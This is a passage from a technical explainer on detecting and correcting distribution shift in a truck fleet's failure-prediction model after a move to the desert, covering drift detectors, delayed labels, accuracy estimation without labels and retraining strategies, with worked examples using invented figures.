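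Waiting also reduces false alarms. *Drift-Aware Online Dynamic Learning for Nonstationary Multivariate Time Series* (2026) describes a system that predicts quality in a sintering plant. It checks for drift only when it has enough samples and a minimum time has passed since the model last adapted. *Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection with Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback in Connected Vehicles* (2026) uses three detectors and raises an alarm only when all of them agree. After a software update to a parking service for connected cars, the alarm came about 10 minutes late. For a truck fleet, a delay of a day or two would usually be acceptable if it meant fewer false alarms.

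### Tests on industrial data

Published results on industrial data are scarce, and many come from simulators. In *Towards Differentiating Between Failures and Domain Shifts in Industrial Data Streams*, Wojak-Strzelecka, Bobek and colleagues (2026) used 10,000 samples from a simulated steel rolling mill. Three of the four changes in the data were harmless switches to a new product, and the other was a bearing failure. A Page–Hinkley detector, applied to a measure of the distance between old and new readings, flagged the product switches after 10, 42 and 15 samples and the bearing failure after 50, with no other alarms.

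The detector could not distinguish the failure from the product switches. Four standard anomaly detectors also failed to do so, marking both as abnormal. Wojak-Strzelecka and colleagues leave it to an engineer to decide which is which, using charts of how much each sensor contributes to the model's output. To automate the decision, they ran the Page–Hinkley test on those contributions. It flagged the failing stand but also two others, probably wrongly. An operator in the desert has the same problem, since a rise in coolant temperature may come from the climate or from a fleet-wide cooling fault.

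*Online Change-Point Detection with Persistent Laplacian Features* (2026) gives false-alarm rates for 11 methods on data from a water-treatment system and an electric motor. The researchers set each method to run for an average of 500 samples between false alarms, then checked it on data without a change. A CUSUM variant called OK-CUSUM averaged between 509 and 542. The paper's own method, PL-CUSUM, raised far fewer false alarms than intended, with an estimated 18,082 samples between them in one motor test and none in the other four tests. At least some methods can therefore roughly match a false-alarm rate set in advance. Whether 500 samples is acceptable depends on the sampling rate. It means a false alarm about every 16 months with daily averages, or about every eight hours with a reading a minute.

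Fast detectors tend to raise more false alarms. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (2026), which covers a range of datasets, reports that the ADWIN detector is among the quickest and the most prone to false alarms, while Page–Hinkley raises fewer but responds more slowly. Tuning a detector to raise no false alarms can make it useless. In *What Changed?* (2026), Page–Hinkley, applied to a model's errors, avoided all false alarms only at a threshold where it missed every change in one of the artificial test streams.

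These delays cannot be converted directly into days for a truck fleet, because they depend on the size of the change and the sampling rate. The operator can measure its own delay by replaying a few months of temperate records, first unaltered to count the false alarms, then with an artificial 5°C rise to count the days until the alarm.

### Data drift without model drift, and the reverse

An alarm does not mean the model has got worse. The best model on the hydraulic rig stayed accurate even though the readings had shifted, and a PSI of 0.65 for coolant temperature could be just as harmless. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a review of research and industry practice, also notes that shifts found by comparing distributions may not affect performance.

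The absence of an alarm does not prove that the model is still reliable either. If unmeasured dust raises the failure rate while every recorded reading stays the same, all four methods are comparing identical data and cannot detect the change at any alarm level. Du Pisanie and colleagues note the same problem in banking, where a debt-collection model's inputs may look stable while inflation is reducing people's ability to pay.

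Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, added artificial changes to seven real datasets and ranked 14 detectors. ABCD(X), which monitors only the inputs, came first on every dataset when the researchers abruptly shuffled the order of the input features, but its average rank was 13.1 when they changed the labels and left the inputs alone. Most detectors did worse when a change came in gradually, as wear from dust would. The researchers put each dataset in random order before adding the changes, which removed any seasonal patterns, so the rankings don't show how well the detectors would work during a desert summer.

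In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026) built a simulator from survey data on mental health in technology companies, then strengthened or weakened individual relationships between variables until a classifier failed. They report that this exposed weaknesses that standard statistical monitors did not detect. An operator could run a similar exercise on truck data before the move, but would have to guess which relationships the desert will alter.

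An alarm should start an investigation, since it can mean a failing sensor, a new software version, different weather or real danger. Bayram, Ahmed and Hallin (2025), in *End-to-End Data Quality-Driven Framework for Machine Learning in Production Environment*, describe a system in a steel plant that retrains automatically when it detects a change. Wojak-Strzelecka and colleagues warn that a system that adapts on its own may learn to treat a failure as normal.

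After an alarm, the most useful check is which temperature bands the trucks have moved into. In the coolant example, the number of trucks in the top band rises from 100 to 400. If the training data contain only a few failures at those temperatures, the operator should inspect some of those trucks before the first month's failure records arrive.

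## Checking whether the predictions come true

To count the model's errors, the operator has to compare each prediction with what later happened to the truck. The tables for the example fleet can list every caught failure, missed failure and false alarm only because the figures are invented. In a real fleet, some of these outcomes are recorded late or not at all.

### Why outcomes are hard to observe

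The operator usually hears about a breakdown soon after it happens, but a truck counts as healthy only after 30 days without one. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) calls this wait the "blind period". Counting only the first week's breakdowns would shorten the wait, but the trucks that broke down that early probably had the clearest symptoms, so the model may look better after a week than after a month.

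Lafrance and colleagues used their simulator to test how delayed labels affect an alarm that goes off when precision drops by more than 5%. The labels arrived immediately or after a week, a month or a year. The alarm went off shortly after the classifier began to fail when labels were immediate, but it never went off during the simulation when they were delayed by months to years, which is realistic for mental-health outcomes.

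Late paperwork adds to the wait, since a crew may patch up a truck on a remote route and not report the repair for weeks. Puttero, Verna and colleagues (2026), in *Subsystem-oriented condition monitoring for connected vehicles using unlabelled data*, note that maintenance records are often incomplete or inconsistent and don't necessarily show when a failure began. Failures are also rare. At the example fleet's temperate base rate, a fleet of 50 trucks has one failure a month.

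If mechanics repair a part after an alarm, it can become impossible to learn whether the part would have failed. For this reason, mechanics do not see the alarms during the trial before the move. Reliabilityweb, a trade publication, observes that good maintenance leaves less information about failures. *SurvCF(t)* (2026), a paper on predictive maintenance, reports that most datasets contain few parts that ran until they failed. It warns that either counting parts replaced before they failed as failures or discarding them biases the results.

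If a part is replaced on schedule after 12 months while it still works, it would have lasted longer, but nobody knows how much longer. *Data Driven Block Replacement Scheduling* (2026) explains that using only the parts that failed makes lifetimes look too short, because the longest-lasting parts are the most likely to reach the replacement date. The standard correction, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, counts each part as a survivor until its replacement. It assumes that the replacement had nothing to do with how soon the part would have failed. That is reasonable for scheduled replacements but wrong for those prompted by an alarm, because the alarm is supposed to pick out parts that are about to fail.

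Hospitals have the same difficulty, because doctors treat the patients a model rates as high-risk, and the treatment changes the outcome. The untreated patients are mostly low-risk. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) shows that monitoring the untreated patients can still be valid if it accounts for their predicted risk, but only if one of two conditions holds. Either the choice of whom to treat is unrelated to the outcome after adjusting for the recorded information, or the bias in that choice stays constant over time. A mechanic who replaces a bearing because it sounds worn breaks the first condition. A move to the desert probably breaks the second, since crews change how they service the trucks.

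### What confirmed alarms leave out

Precision, the share of alarms that mechanics confirm, is the easiest figure to collect because the flagged trucks are already in the workshop. It doesn't count failures in unflagged trucks, so it can rise while missed failures increase, as happened in the example fleet when only the base rate went up.

Even precision depends on how the operator records a repaired truck. In the example fleet's worst desert month, the model flags 224 trucks, 40 of which would fail, and misses another 40 that would fail. Suppose mechanics replace the part on every flagged truck and all 40 missed trucks break down.

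| How the operator records flagged trucks (invented figures) | Counted as failures | Measured precision | Measured sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All healthy, because none broke down | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| All failed, because a workshop changed the part | 224 | 100% | 85% |
| By the condition of the old part, judged correctly | 40 | 18% | 50% |
| By its condition, with a fifth of the sound parts judged as failing | 77 | 34% | 66% |

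The second rule resembles Scania's. It may do little harm before a model is in use, but once mechanics act on the alarms, every false alarm counts as a correct prediction.

### Recovering the missing outcomes

For flagged trucks, the best evidence is the removed part. The mechanic should measure it against written limits and record the result, because "replaced as advised" doesn't record its condition. A worn part might still have lasted three months, so some of these judgements will be wrong. The last row of the table shows the effect of judging too generously. It helps if the mechanic doesn't know whether the model flagged the truck.

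For unflagged trucks, the operator can match breakdown reports to earlier predictions. To do this, the operator has to store every prediction with its date and the alarm threshold in force at the time, and set a matching rule in advance. Under one reasonable rule, a failure counts as caught if the model flagged the truck between 2 and 30 days beforehand. A failure flagged only an hour beforehand would count as a miss, because that is too late to plan a repair. The breakdown reports also have to include recoveries by other units and roadside repairs.

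Breakdown reports miss the faults that routine servicing happens to fix, and they arrive after the harm is done. Random inspection of unflagged trucks avoids both problems. If an inspection reveals every fault that would cause a failure within 30 days, the chance that n inspections find at least one is

1 − (1 − n/U)^M, approximately,

where U is the number of unflagged trucks and M the number of missed failures among them. For 60 inspections in temperate use, this is 1 − (1 − 60/935)⁴, or about 23%. In the worst desert month, it is 1 − (1 − 60/776)⁴⁰, or about 96%. If each inspection had only a 50% chance of revealing the fault, the figures would fall to 12% and 79%.

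Such a sample can reveal a problem much sooner than it can measure its size. In the worst desert month, 60 inspections would find about 3 coming failures. Scaled up to the fleet, that suggests 39 missed failures, with a 95% confidence interval of 8 to 108. With 40 failures caught, the sensitivity could be anywhere from 27% to 83%. Even 60 clean inspections would be compatible with a 5% risk of failure per unflagged truck.

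At the costs assumed earlier, the inspections would pay for themselves in that month, since sixty of them cost 600 units and preventing three failures saves 1,500. In temperate use, they would save only about 130 units on average, so the rest of the money would be spent on information. A computer should draw the sample, because mechanics will tend to pick the trucks that look worst or are parked nearest, and the results won't represent the fleet. The operator can inspect more of the trucks driving off-road with full loads, as long as it records each truck's chance of selection and corrects for it.

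A more drastic method is to withhold some alarms at random. *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models*, a 2020 paper on hospital alerts, describes a randomized trial as the ideal way to find out how many bad outcomes the alerts prevent. A truck operator could hide a tenth of the alarms from the workshop, excluding those for any part whose failure could injure someone. In the worst desert month, this would affect about 22 trucks, of which 4 would fail, at a cost of 2,000 units. The estimated precision would be 18%, with a confidence interval from 5% to 40%. That is a high cost for an estimate with such a wide interval, so careful records of removed parts will usually be the better choice.

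### How long it takes to detect a fall in sensitivity

Once the records include both caught and missed failures, the operator can test whether sensitivity has fallen from 80% to 50%. A sequential likelihood-ratio test starts with a ratio of 1 and updates it after every failure. A missed failure is 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 times as likely at 50% sensitivity as at 80%, so each miss multiplies the ratio by 2.5. Each caught failure multiplies it by 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. The alarm goes off when the ratio reaches 100, which takes at least six misses.

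If sensitivity is still 80%, the ratio is a martingale, because 0.2 × 2.5 + 0.8 × 0.625 = 1, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 1%, however often the operator looks. An ordinary significance test repeated every day has no such limit. If sensitivity has fallen to 50%, the logarithm of the ratio grows on average by

0.5·ln 2.5 + 0.5·ln 0.625 = 0.223

per failure. Reaching ln 100 = 4.61 takes about 4.61/0.223, or 21 failures on average. The true average is slightly higher, since the last miss usually carries the ratio past 100.

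| Fleet (invented base rates) | Failures in 30 days | Average time to detect the fall |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 trucks, desert | 80 | 8 days |
| 1,000 trucks, temperate | 20 | 1 month |
| 50 trucks, desert | 4 | 5 months |
| 50 trucks, temperate | 1 | 21 months |

These times assume that the operator records every outcome immediately. If all records arrive three weeks late, the 8 days become 29. Uneven delays are worse. If the workshop confirms an alarm within two days but the record of a roadside breakdown takes a month to reach the database, the early records will consist mostly of caught failures, and the ratio will fall when it should rise.

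Missing records can prevent the test from detecting a fall in sensitivity. If half the breakdowns among unflagged trucks are never recorded, the data for the worst desert month will show 40 caught failures and 20 missed ones, an apparent sensitivity of 67%. At that level the ratio does not tend to grow, so the alarm may never go off. The generous judgements of removed parts in the earlier table, which gave 66%, would weaken the test nearly as much. For the same reason, the test is unlikely to detect a real fall to 70%. A version designed to detect that smaller fall would need about 163 failures, or two months of data from the full fleet.

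The operator should start the test on the day the trucks arrive. If the test had already run through 80 failures at home with the model working normally, the desert alarm would typically come about 69 failures later than if it had started on arrival. Resetting the ratio to 1 whenever it drops below 1 avoids this delay and turns the test into a CUSUM, with false alarms at least 100 failures apart on average.

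### Estimating accuracy without outcomes

Several methods are meant to estimate a model's accuracy from its own outputs, without the five-month wait for labels. The simplest sign to watch is the number of alarms. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a literature review, points out that a change in the predictions can be observed without labels but doesn't prove that performance has fallen. An operator who saw the example fleet's alarms rise from 65 to 110 couldn't tell from the count how many were false.

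Confidence-based estimation goes further by treating the model's risk scores as true probabilities. Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Estimation in Binary Classification Using Calibrated Confidence*, add up the scores of the flagged trucks (to put it in fleet terms) to estimate how many failures the model has caught. The scores of the unflagged trucks add up to the number missed, so

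estimated sensitivity ≈ (sum of scores of flagged trucks) / (sum of all scores).

This works if the model is calibrated, meaning that 10% of the trucks with a score of 10% fail, and likewise for every other score. The method also gives a confidence interval, because the actual number of failures varies by chance even when the probabilities are correct.

A model that is calibrated in temperate conditions may not be calibrated in the desert. Suppose, for simplicity, that the model gives every flagged truck a score of 24.6% and every unflagged truck 0.43%, the correct averages in temperate use.

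| Example fleet (invented) | Caught: estimated / actual | Missed: estimated / actual | Sensitivity: estimated / actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperate | 16 / 16 | 4 / 4 | 80% / 80% |
| Desert, higher base rate only | 27 / 64 | 4 / 16 | 88% / 80% |
| Desert, worse detection too | 55 / 40 | 3 / 40 | 94% / 50% |

In the last row, the estimated sensitivity rises to 94% because the method counts each new false alarm as 0.246 of a caught failure. An operator relying on this estimate would think the model had improved.

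Kivimäki and colleagues tested the method on eight real datasets, drawing 500 cases at a time. On data like the training data, the average error in estimated accuracy was below half a percentage point. After a shift, it was below 4 points for six datasets, 6.2 for another and 31.6 for the last, which came from an online tutoring system. The true accuracy there was 58.6%, so the method must have put it at about 90%. Its error for precision was 37.5 points. (The paper labels these figures mean absolute errors, but some are so small beside their own spread that errors in opposite directions must have cancelled out.)

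The dataset most like a truck fleet was about unemployment, and 3.4% of its cases were positive. The average error in estimated sensitivity was 1.2 points, but the error in a single batch of 500 commonly ranged up to 18 points either way. A batch that size contains about 17 positive cases, so one or two of them can change the true sensitivity by several points.

Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, try to repair the calibration. They use a classifier to separate old readings from new ones, as in drift detection, and give more weight to the old cases that resemble the new data. They then refit the link between scores and outcomes on the weighted cases and add up the corrected scores. They report that their method, PAPE, outperformed every other method tested across 959 combinations of census dataset and model. But the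 shift was mild compared with a move to the desert, because each model was trained on one US state in 2015 and tested on the same state in 2017 and 2018.

PAPE assumes that the risk for given readings has not changed. *Probabilistic Adaptive Performance Estimation*, documentation from NannyML, the company where most of the researchers work, warns of inaccurate results if this assumption is false. It also says the method will likely fail if the new inputs fall in a region with no earlier data. The example fleet has no temperate records above 36°C, so PAPE has nothing to reweight for a truck running at 45°C.

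A faulty sensor can also break the assumption. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) studied a model that predicts which customers will cancel a music subscription. In one test, they increased the share of customers who listened less. In another, they simulated a data fault that set the recorded listening of half the customers to zero. They then compared two methods of estimating the F1 score with a baseline that treated the score as unchanged.

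| Mean error in estimated F1 | Customers changed | Data fault | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume no change | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Reweight old cases to resemble new ones | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Match each new case to an old one and copy its label | 0.41 | 0.05 | 0.36 |

Each method worked for one cause and did worse than no method for the other. A fleet with hotter engines and dusty air-flow meters would be in the last column. Leest and colleagues get better estimates by reweighting old, labelled records and also reproducing the known data faults in them. An operator who had measured the effect of dust on the meter could do this by lowering the airflow readings in its temperate records. But in a 12-week example with labels 37 days late, their method missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the cancellation rate nearly doubled. The example fleet's failure rate rises more than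 that, to four times its original level.

Other methods change what the estimate relies on:

- Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, correct the scores separately for each class, because models trained on unbalanced data tend to be overconfident about the common class and underconfident about the rare one. They report 43% less estimation error on real-world image classification.
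- *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) compares the model's outputs with the mix of labels in the training data. Most errors stayed below 0.1, while average confidence did worse as the mix of predictions shifted. For trucks, that reference would be a 2% failure rate, which is wrong in the desert.
- Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, use disagreement between models as an alarm, and report few false alarms when a shift does no harm.
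- *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) brings in a second, more general model, on the grounds that a shift amplifies the biases in the first model's outputs.

None of them can account for concept shift. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that, without assumptions about the shift, nobody can determine a model's accuracy from old labelled data and new unlabelled data. In the dust example, trucks with identical readings had a risk of 3.6% at home and 12.6% in the desert. A method that uses only the readings and the model's outputs gives the same answer in both places, so it must be wrong in at least one. In Solozobov's tests on about 590,000 card transactions, a combination of label-free indicators detected every shift that changed the inputs, but none that changed only the link between inputs and fraud.

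No single estimator is best, even for covariate shift. In *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025) found that average confidence often beat more complex methods on synthetic data, but the ranking depended heavily on the case. Before the move, an operator can check an estimator by hiding the labels from its hottest depot, estimating the model's sensitivity there, and comparing the estimate with the true value. After the move, the operator should save each estimate and compare it with the first month's breakdowns and inspections. If the estimate was 94% and the records give 50%, the operator should stop using the estimator.

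## What to do when the model no longer fits

If the first month's records show that the model catches only half of the coming failures, the operator should protect the trucks first, because they will keep breaking down during a correction that may take months. The operator should then rule out sensor and data-handling faults, identify the kind of shift, choose a correction, test it, and release it while keeping the old version available. Retraining before checking for these faults may build one into the new model. For example, if dust on the air-flow meters has lowered the readings, a model trained on those readings will become inaccurate again once the crews clean the meters.

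### Falling back on inspections

The simplest fallback is to inspect every truck. Mechanics would look at the flagged trucks anyway, so the extra cost is one inspection for each unflagged truck, and the benefit is finding the failures that the model missed. If inspections find every fault, inspecting all the trucks is cheaper than relying on the model when

cost of a missed failure / cost of an inspection > unflagged trucks / missed failures.

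| Example fleet, 30 days (invented) | Unflagged trucks | Missed failures | Break-even cost of a missed failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperate | 935 | 4 | 234 inspections |
| Desert, higher base rate only | 890 | 16 | 56 inspections |
| Desert, worse detection too | 776 | 40 | 19 inspections |

In the cost scheme that Dimidov and colleagues used, missing a truck that is about to fail costs 50 times as much as a needless check. By that measure, the operator should rely on the model at home and inspect every truck in the worst desert month. In the middle case, the two options cost nearly the same. A breakdown on a remote desert route probably costs more than the scheme assumes, which would favour inspecting every truck in that case too.

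Real inspections miss some faults. If they find only half, the break-even in the worst month doubles to 39 inspections, which is still below 50.

The workshop may not be able to do 1,000 inspections in 30 days, or about 33 a day. Suppose it can manage 500 in the worst desert month. Choosing trucks at random would find 40 of the 80 coming failures. Starting with the 224 flagged trucks would find 40, and the remaining 276 inspections would find about 14 more. So a model that is too poor to rely on can still be useful for deciding which trucks to inspect first. For parts whose wear a mechanic can't see, replacement at shorter fixed intervals is the better fallback.

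### Ruling out faulty data

Running counters are the easiest readings to check because they should never fall. Dimidov and colleagues found that some values in Scania's counters dipped briefly and recovered, while others dropped and stayed low, for instance after a software update to a control unit or a lost connection to the device that transmits the data. The researchers smoothed over the dips and repaired the lasting drops by adding the lost amount back to every later reading. They suspect that some counters also wrongly jump upwards, but these faults are hard to spot because a jump can look like heavy use.

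The operator should also check for missing values. Kharazian and colleagues list several causes, including trucks without the sensor, software that was not set to log the signal, and communication problems. In their data, less than 1% of each feature's values were missing. If a sensor's share of missing values rises to 10% after the move, the operator should investigate the cause before attributing the rise to the climate.

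A temperature or airflow reading can be wrong and still look possible. The best check is a physical test, such as swapping the air-flow meters of two similar trucks when one shows a low reading. If the low reading moves with the meter, the meter is at fault.

*An Efficient Model Maintenance Approach for MLOps* (Majidi, Khomh and colleagues, 2024) describes a standard pipeline, based on Google's definitions, that checks new data and decides automatically whether to retrain the model or stop. An unexpected format stops the pipeline, while a significant change in the values triggers retraining. Retraining on this trigger is risky in the desert because a faulty sensor also changes the values, and the pipeline would then train a new model on bad readings. A person should check the sensors before retraining starts.

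### Finding out which kind of shift has occurred

Once the operator trusts the readings, the most informative check is to group trucks by the model's score and compare each group's predicted risk with the share of its trucks that failed. The pattern of differences depends on the cause of the drift. In this invented example, the model's scores were accurate in the temperate climate.

| Predicted risk | Actual risk: covariate shift only | Actual risk: label shift, 2% to 8% | Actual risk: dust adds a separate 5% risk |
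|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 4% | 6% |
| 10% | 10% | 32% | 15% |
| 30% | 30% | 65% | 34% |

The first pattern assumes that the model also learned the correct risk for readings in the desert range. If it didn't, errors will concentrate among trucks with unfamiliar readings. Under label shift, the odds of failure rise by the same factor in every group. Dust that no sensor records mostly damages trucks with low scores.

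Label shift can also be tested directly, because under it failing trucks get the same distribution of scores as before. The example fleet has 480 failures in its temperate records and 80 in its first desert month, enough for a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to detect a gap of about 16 percentage points between the two cumulative score distributions. In the worst case, sensitivity falls from 80% to 50%, which produces a gap of at least 30 points, so the test would probably rule out pure label shift.

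A smaller fleet will struggle to collect enough labels to fill the table. *Time to Retrain? (2024)* presents a detector for concept shift that needs few labels. On one company's private dataset, it was 57.1% more precise than the best existing method while using 99% fewer labels. That is promising, but nobody outside the company can check the result. Choosing which cases to label is also more practical when someone can label them on request, whereas a truck's outcome takes 30 days however the operator selects the truck.

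A move to the desert will often produce a mixture of shifts, which *Shift Happens (2021)* classes as "other types of shift". The operator can still correct for the largest cause first and see how much error remains.

| Main cause | Correction | Desert outcomes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Label shift | Adjust the predicted probabilities | Enough to estimate the base rate |
| Covariate shift | Reweight old records and retrain | None, if the old records cover the new conditions |
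| Concept shift | Collect new labels and retrain | Many |

### Correcting the probabilities

If b is the old base rate and b′ the new one, *Shift Happens* gives the corrected version of a predicted risk p as

p′ = p·(b′/b) / [p·(b′/b) + (1 − p)·(1 − b′)/(1 − b)].

For the example fleet, b is 2% and b′ is 8%. For a truck with a predicted risk of 10%, the numerator is 0.10 × 0.08/0.02 = 0.40. The denominator is 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.92/0.98 = 1.245, so the corrected risk is 0.40/1.245, or about 32%.

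The correction takes seconds and keeps the trucks in the same order of risk, but it results in more of them being flagged. At the costs assumed earlier, a truck is worth flagging when its risk is above about 2%, which now corresponds to an uncorrected score of 0.47%. An operator who can't alter the supplier's model could get the same result by lowering the alarm threshold to that score.

Engineers can estimate the new base rate from the first month's failures, or from the scores alone using an algorithm by Saerens and colleagues. The algorithm starts with a guess at the base rate, corrects every score accordingly, takes the average corrected score as the next guess, and repeats until the guess settles. It assumes calibrated scores, which modern neural networks generally don't produce. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (Alexandari,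 Kundaje and Shrikumar, 2019) found that calibrating the scores first made the algorithm perform very well, even compared with newer methods that require retraining.

Both the correction and the algorithm depend on an assumption that *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors (2025)* states explicitly: the readings for each outcome keep the same distribution. The reason is clear from Bayes' rule in terms of odds:

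odds of failure = base-rate odds × (how common the readings are among failing trucks / how common they are among healthy trucks).

The correction updates the first factor but keeps the temperate value of the second, which is the rate of flags among failing trucks divided by the rate among healthy ones. In temperate conditions, the model flags 80% of failing trucks and 5% of healthy ones, so the second factor is 16. In the worst desert month, it flags 50% of failing trucks and 20% of healthy ones, so the factor is only 2.5.

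| Example fleet, worst desert month (invented) | Average score before correction | After correction | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged trucks | 24.6% | 58.2% | 17.9% |
| Unflagged trucks | 0.4% | 1.8% | 5.2% |

The correction makes the estimate for flagged trucks much worse. The estimate for unflagged trucks improves but is still far too low. An easy way to catch the problem is to add up the corrected scores. The total is 144 predicted failures, but the records show 80.

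Estimating the base rate from the scores would be worse still. If sensitivity and specificity haven't changed, the share of trucks flagged at base rate b′ is 0.80b′ + 0.05(1 − b′). When only the base rate rises, the model flags 11% of the fleet, and solving for b′ correctly gives 8%. In the worst month, the model flags 22.4%, and the same calculation gives 23%, nearly three times the true base rate.

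### Reweighting old records

Under covariate shift, the old records still show the correct risk for each set of readings, but they contain too few of the readings that are common in the desert. To correct for this, the operator can weight each record by Q(x)/P(x), the frequency of its readings in the desert divided by their frequency in temperate conditions, and retrain the model. The operator can estimate the weights with a classifier that separates old readings from new. Reweighting helps most when the model is too simple to fit the whole range of readings well, because the retrained model will fit desert readings better and the others less well.

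Weighting the old records to match desert conditions can give a few of them most of the influence. In the example fleet's records, 2% of truck-months averaged above 30°C, and these include about 10 of the 480 failures. Suppose 60% of desert truck-months are that hot. Each hot truck-month then gets a weight of 0.60/0.02 = 30, and each cooler one gets 0.40/0.98 = 0.41. The 10 hot failures carry 61% of the total weight among failures. Measured by effective sample size (the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of their squares), the 480 failures are equivalent to about 27 equally weighted ones.

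Reweighting cannot help above 36°C, because the example fleet has no records there to reweight. It also leaves the link between readings and risk unchanged, so it does not correct for the effects of unmeasured dust.

### Retraining when mechanics have changed the outcomes

Correcting for concept shift requires outcomes from the desert. At 80 failures a month, the full example fleet would need six months to record as many failures there as it has from home. The number needed depends heavily on the model. For remaining-life models, Le and Nguyen show that the number of complete failure histories required for a given guarantee rises in proportion to the model's flexibility. On a standard set of jet-engine simulations with 21 sensors, their flexibility measure is 22 for a linear model and 3,200 for a neural network with 50,000 weights. Building in the correct physics of wear lowers the neural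 network's figure to 23, though the wrong physics can make predictions worse. Le and Nguyen's estimates differed from published benchmarks by a factor of two to three on average. The difference in data requirements is a good reason to make the first desert model simple.

Inspecting every truck makes labels harder to get, because few trucks will then break down. Someone therefore has to record the condition of removed parts from the first day of the fallback.

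Earlier repairs can ruin the labels even without a fallback. If mechanics changed the part on all 224 flagged trucks in the worst desert month, a rule like Scania's would record 264 failures, 184 of them false alarms. A model trained on these labels would copy the old model's mistakes. The opposite rule, which counts a truck as healthy if it didn't break down, is more dangerous because it would label the 40 failures with recognizable symptoms as healthy, and the new model would learn to ignore those symptoms.

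The operator should label repaired trucks by the condition of the old part and leave out trucks with no record of it. The model also needs the age of the part as an input, because a truck with 200,000 km on the odometer may have a two-week-old part.

### Separate, pooled and environment-aware models

Once the operator has some desert outcomes, it can train a model on them alone. That model will reflect desert conditions, but it has to learn from a few dozen failures everything the temperate records already show, such as what a failing bearing looks like. Training on both sets of records keeps that information, and a compressor model trained on both seasons did much better than models trained on either season alone.

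Pooling temperate and desert records also works poorly if the same readings carry different risks in the two climates. In the dust example, trucks with identical readings had a risk of 3.6% at home and 12.6% in the desert. With ten temperate records for every desert one, a pooled model would predict (10 × 3.6% + 12.6%)/11 = 4.4% in both places, so the desert trucks would still look safe.

Adding an input that records whether the truck was in the desert fixes this. But the input stands for everything that changed with the move, including servicing and any new air intake, and it is not useful for predictions in a second desert with finer dust. Measured temperature, distance on unpaved roads and dust exposure would transfer better, if both sets of records contain them.

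There is also a middle way between separate and pooled models. Zhou, Serban and Gebraeel (2014), in *Degradation-Based Residual Life Prediction Under Different Environments*, model how parts wear, treating the type of environment as a variable that the method can infer if nobody recorded it. Each environment gets its own average wear curve. The estimate of how much parts vary around that curve is a compromise:

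estimate used = (1 − λ) × estimate from this environment + λ × estimate from all environments.

At λ = 0 the estimates are separate, and at λ = 1 they are pooled. Zhou and colleagues choose λ by testing on held-out data. An operator with 80 desert failures would probably need a high λ at first and a lower one as records accumulate. The method assumes that a part stays in one environment for its whole life, which isn't true of an engine that was already half worn when it arrived in the desert.

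### Adapting before the desert failures arrive

Domain adaptation uses unlabelled readings from the new setting to adjust a model trained in the old one. Many methods do this by making the two sets of readings look alike. A crude version would subtract each fleet's average coolant temperature from its readings, so that a normal desert truck looks like a normal temperate one. That helps if the extra heat is harmless, but if the heat damages the engine, the adjustment removes the temperature difference that could have warned of the damage.

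Zhang and colleagues made a more targeted correction to their aircraft compressor model, which had large errors on longer-lived units. The model measured a compressor's age relative to the lifespans of the training compressors, so one that lasted 11,300 flight hours spent much of its life at ages outside the training data. The correction fits a line to the new compressor's early decline in surge margin (its distance from unstable airflow), extends the line to the level at which earlier compressors came off the aircraft, and rescales age to the resulting lifespan. It does not require the new compressor to fail first.

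For that long-lived compressor, adapting the model reduced the average error from 1,952 hours to 1,149, and changing the model type as well reduced it to 761. In a larger test on 18 compressors, each left out of training in turn, the mean error fell from 1,276 hours to 412. The paper's text reports 15 improvements, but its table shows 16, with worse predictions for the other two compressors. For a compressor that the original model already handled well, adaptation was unnecessary and raised the error from 128 hours to 245 with the same type of model.

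An operator would see larger errors than these. The model predicts the fraction of life left, and Zhang and colleagues converted it to hours using each compressor's true lifespan, which nobody knows in advance. Their method overestimated one lifespan of 9,665 hours by 21%, which alone would add an error of about 2,000 hours for a new unit. The idea could still suit trucks if some reading declines steadily with wear. The method did badly where the early trend was noisy, and Zhang and colleagues suggest checking for noise before trusting the result.

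Large pretrained time-series models offer another way to manage with fewer labels. In *Time-Series Foundation Model Embeddings for Remaining Useful Life Estimation*, El-Ghoussani, De Vita and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on the output of one such model, Chronos-2, which they left unchanged, to predict when Nokia devices would next need repair. The mean error was 44 days for one type of device and 64 for another, compared with 88 and 95 for the best conventional model. They tested on later records than they trained on, which is stricter than a random split, but left changes in operating conditions to future work. They also used 297,345 labelled hourly samples for the first type of device and don't say how many failures these represent, so the result doesn't show that the method works with a few dozen failures.

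Karaouli, Coquenet and colleagues (2025) report less favourable results for pretrained models in *How Foundational are Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting?* Without further training, a model's performance depended strongly on the fields its training data came from. Even after fine-tuning, pretrained models did not consistently outperform small dedicated ones by enough to justify their size. The study tested forecasting, not failure prediction. For now, a pretrained model is worth including in a comparison, but there is little reason to expect it to solve the desert problem by itself.

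### Learning the desert without forgetting home

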